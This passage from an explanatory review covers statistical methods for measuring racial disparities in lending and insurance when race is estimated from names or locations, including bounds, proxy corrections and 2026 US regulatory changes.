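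Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' race. They estimated race from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract, a small area used for official statistics.

Assigned labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Auditors often label only people whose estimated probability of belonging to a group exceeds a threshold, and drop the rest. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement, and the share of people dropped rose from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is better, because its smaller error came from opposing errors that partly cancelled, as under rule C.

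Weighting understated the same gaps, which, by the covariance formula, implies that lenders on average approved white applicants more often than Black and Hispanic applicants from the same tract. This does not prove that lenders considered race, since incomes and credit histories may differ between groups within a tract.

### Estimated race in regression audits

Xin and colleagues tested how replacing reported race with estimated race affects a regression audit that uses the coefficient for each race to measure disparity.

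The researchers took 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes from North Carolina's voter file, which records names, addresses and self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a hypothetical driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The car, credit and driving record were the same for everyone, so premiums could differ by race only through age, sex and location. They then labelled each voter with the most likely race according to BIFSG.

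The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters. The controls are age, sex, and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

| | Reported race | Estimated race | Reported race, with controls | Estimated race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 | $1.74 | $2.27 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 | $1.08 | $1.14 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 | $1.18 | $1.18 |
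| Other | $2.53 | $2.93 | $1.34 | $1.39 |

The labels were correct for 81% of voters, but they overstated the disparity for Black voters by 29% without controls and 31% with them. The controls brought the other groups' estimates to within about 5% of the correct figures.

Two effects worked against each other. First, mislabelling mixed the groups. The method labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the voters it labelled Black were white. Mixing alone would have reduced the measured disparity for Black voters from $2.66 to $1.71. Xin and colleagues prove that mixing always narrows differences between groups if each pair of groups exchanges equal numbers of people. That condition held only loosely here, since the method labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black.

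Second, both the mistakes and the premiums depended on location. The method tended to assign people to the group that was unusually common in their ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number expected from the statewide share, the method overcounted Black voters by about 22 more. Mislabelling also remained correlated with the part of the premium that reported race did not explain, even after the researchers accounted for each ZIP code's racial make-up and economic conditions.

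This dataset resembles lender A because the price depends heavily on a feature that is also used to estimate race. Weighting by probability would probably have come closer to the correct disparities, at least without controls. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit, so the distortion could be larger or smaller in an actual audit. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

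### Treating the estimated groups equally

If a lender tries to avoid these problems by making its decisions independent of the estimated labels, the decisions can still depend on the true groups. The counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* shows how this can happen even if the model uses only the features from which it estimates the labels.

The example uses one feature with values between 0 and 1. Of 100 people in group 1, 80 have values below 0.5 and 20 have values above 0.75. Of 100 people in group 0, 60 have values between 0.5 and 0.75 and 40 have values above 0.75. Values are spread evenly within each range. The best guess is "group 1" below 0.5 and "group 0" above 0.5.

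The model adds 0.3 to values below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from the others. Both labelled groups then have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so the scores are independent of the label. But 60 of the 100 people in group 0 score below 0.55, compared with 40 in group 1. The label puts everyone with a value above 0.5 in one category, but the lower part of that range contains only group 0 and the upper part contains members of both groups. Weighting by the probability of group membership at each value would reveal the difference.

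The paper also shows that a correction designed for true groups can fail when a lender applies it to estimated ones. In the second counterexample, the correction gives both groups the same score distribution if the lender knows everyone's group. If the lender estimates group membership instead, half of one group and a quarter of the other receive scores in the upper half of the range. The paper says researchers may already have taken the general result for granted, but reports finding no earlier proof.

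### Bounds on the true gap

Lender C and the lottery lender both deny 400 northerners and no southerners, so an auditor with only postcodes and decisions sees identical records. The true gap is 80 points for one and 48 for the other, so no estimator can be correct for both. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) therefore calculates the range of gaps consistent with such records.

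Suppose a share p of the people in a place belong to group 1, and the lender denies a share d of everyone there. The share who both belong to group 1 and receive a denial must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;p+d-1)\;\le\;P(S=1,\,D=1\mid\text{place})\;\le\;\min(p,\,d).$$

In the north, p and d are both 0.8 for lender C, so this share lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and between 300 and 400 of the denied northerners belong to group 1. If 300 do, the lender denies 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a gap of 40 percentage points. If 400 do, it denies 80% of group 1 and none of group 0, a gap of 80 points.

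| | True gap | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 60 points | 60 points | 60 points |
| Rule B | 0 | −40 points | 40 points |
| Rule C | 80 points | 40 points | 80 points |
| Rule D | 18 points | −10 points | 70 points |

The range for lender A is a single value because everyone in a postcode gets the same answer. Lender B's records are consistent with a large disparity. For example, a lender that denied half of each postcode could deny 250 members of group 1 in the north, and all 100 members of group 1 plus 150 members of group 0 in the south. It would then deny 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, but both estimators would give a gap of zero. Better proxies narrow the range, and proxies that identify everyone's group reduce it to a single value.

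Bharti, Yi and Sulam, in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, derive similar limits for equalised odds. Their auditor has an estimate of each person's group and knows how often the estimates are wrong, but has no records that contain both group and true outcome. Suppose a lender approves half of the people who would repay in each postcode, and the auditor estimates group from postcode. The two estimated groups then have equal approval rates among people who would repay. If the estimates are wrong for 20% of people, the true rates could differ by as much as 72 percentage points. If they are wrong for only 2%, the rates could differ by at most 7 points.

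Bharti and colleagues also show that equalising error rates between estimated groups minimises the largest possible violation if the two kinds of labelling mistake are equally common. Otherwise, a deliberate difference in error rates between the estimated groups makes the largest possible violation smaller.

### Using a small sample with recorded groups

Some organisations can learn the true group of a few people through a voluntary survey or by matching records to a public register. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses such a sample to narrow the bounds.

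They combine the weighted estimate with a linear estimate, which fits a straight line to decisions against the estimated probability of group membership, b. The slope extrapolates from mixed neighbourhoods to imaginary ones where everybody belongs to the same group. In large samples,

$$\text{weighted gap}=\text{true gap}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(D,S\mid b)]}{\text{Var}(S)},$$

$$\text{linear gap}=\text{true gap}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(D,b\mid S)]}{\text{Var}(b)}.$$

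If both average covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Auditors need the small sample only to determine the signs of the covariances, and they compute the estimates from the full dataset.

The milder version of rule C denies 200 of the 400 group 1 members in the north and nobody else. The true gap is 40 points, but weighting gives 24. The denial rate rises by 40 points as group 1's share rises from 20% in the south to 80% in the north, so the linear estimate is 40/0.6, or 67 points.

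The sample should show that the lender denies group 1 more often than group 0 in the north, and that within group 1 it denies northerners more often than southerners. Both covariances are then positive, and the true gap must be between 24 and 67 points. For the same records, the method of Kallus and colleagues gives a range of 0 to 40 points. Together, the two methods narrow the range to 24 to 40 points.

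On voter data, Elzayn and colleagues' bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods. But if the signs differ, both estimates err in the same direction, and the true gap does not lie between them. The true gap may therefore fall outside the bounds when the sample is too small or unrepresentative to establish the signs.

### Weak proxies

An accurate estimate of someone's race is itself a privacy problem. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proposes using deliberately inaccurate estimates and correcting the resulting fairness measurement.

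The correction is simplest when labelling mistakes are unrelated to decisions within each group. If w₁ and w₀ are the shares of people wrongly included in the two labelled groups, then

$$\text{estimated gap}=(1-w_1-w_0)\times\text{true gap}.$$

If 30% of the people an auditor assigns to each of two groups actually belong to the other, a true gap of 20 percentage points between the groups appears as 8. The auditor can divide the measured gap by 0.4 to recover the true one, but must first learn the error rates without knowing anyone's group.

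Zhu and colleagues do this by comparing three proxies. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each proxy is equally accurate for both. If two proxies are correct for shares a₁ and a₂ of people, and their mistakes are independent within each group, then

$$2\times P(\text{they agree})-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1).$$

Three proxies form three pairs, whose agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees 58% of the time and the proxies are better than guessing, each is 70% accurate. Zhu and colleagues use a more general version that allows accuracy to vary by group. They estimate error rates separately for each decision, which allows mistakes to depend on the decision.

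Without correction, estimating race from surnames in the COMPAS reoffending data gave disparities of about 0.02 for models whose true disparities exceeded 0.10. It also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when the opposite was true. Zhu and colleagues report much more accurate results after correction, even with proxies that were only 69% accurate.

The privacy benefit depends partly on who holds the estimates. Someone with three proxies, each 70% accurate and with independent errors, can take a majority vote and be right 78% of the time. Such proxies are hard to find, because families share surnames and neighbourhoods.

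### Proxies that are right on average

An audit can work without identifying each person's group correctly. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* proposes that an organisation with access to S train a proxy for others to use, and require it to be right on average over certain sets of people. For measuring demographic parity, the proxy's average predicted probability of group membership among the people a classifier approves should match the true share of group members among them. For comparing error rates, the two should match among the people the classifier gets wrong.

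In the lending example, a proxy that gives every northerner an 80% probability of belonging to group 1, and every southerner 20%, meets the first requirement for any rule that uses only postcode. It fails for lender C because it counts 0.8 × 400 = 320 members of group 1 among the people denied, when there are 400. The organisation training the proxy therefore has to anticipate what kinds of classifier others will audit with it, and the guarantee does not cover a lender that secretly uses S.

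### Regulatory practice in 2026

US federal regulators now have less use for estimated race. Before its new rule took effect, the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A gap between estimated groups is not direct evidence of intent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its fair lending examinations, as Cooley reports. The Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims by August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

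Regulators are also reducing the data available for checking estimates. Under a second CFPB rule, issued in May, lenders no longer have to report prices, reasons for denial or detailed racial and ethnic categories for small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Some of these changes may not last. The rule that removed disparate impact was challenged in court for the second time in October, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

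Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft insurance testing framework and a New York circular both allow insurers to infer race statistically when they don't have it on record. Colorado's draft also calls for regressions that control for approved pricing factors, the kind of audit that overstated the disparity for Black voters in North Carolina. As an alternative, Xin and colleagues point to a UK government proposal for trusted third parties, which could hold people's demographic data and compare the groups without revealing anyone's group to the insurer.
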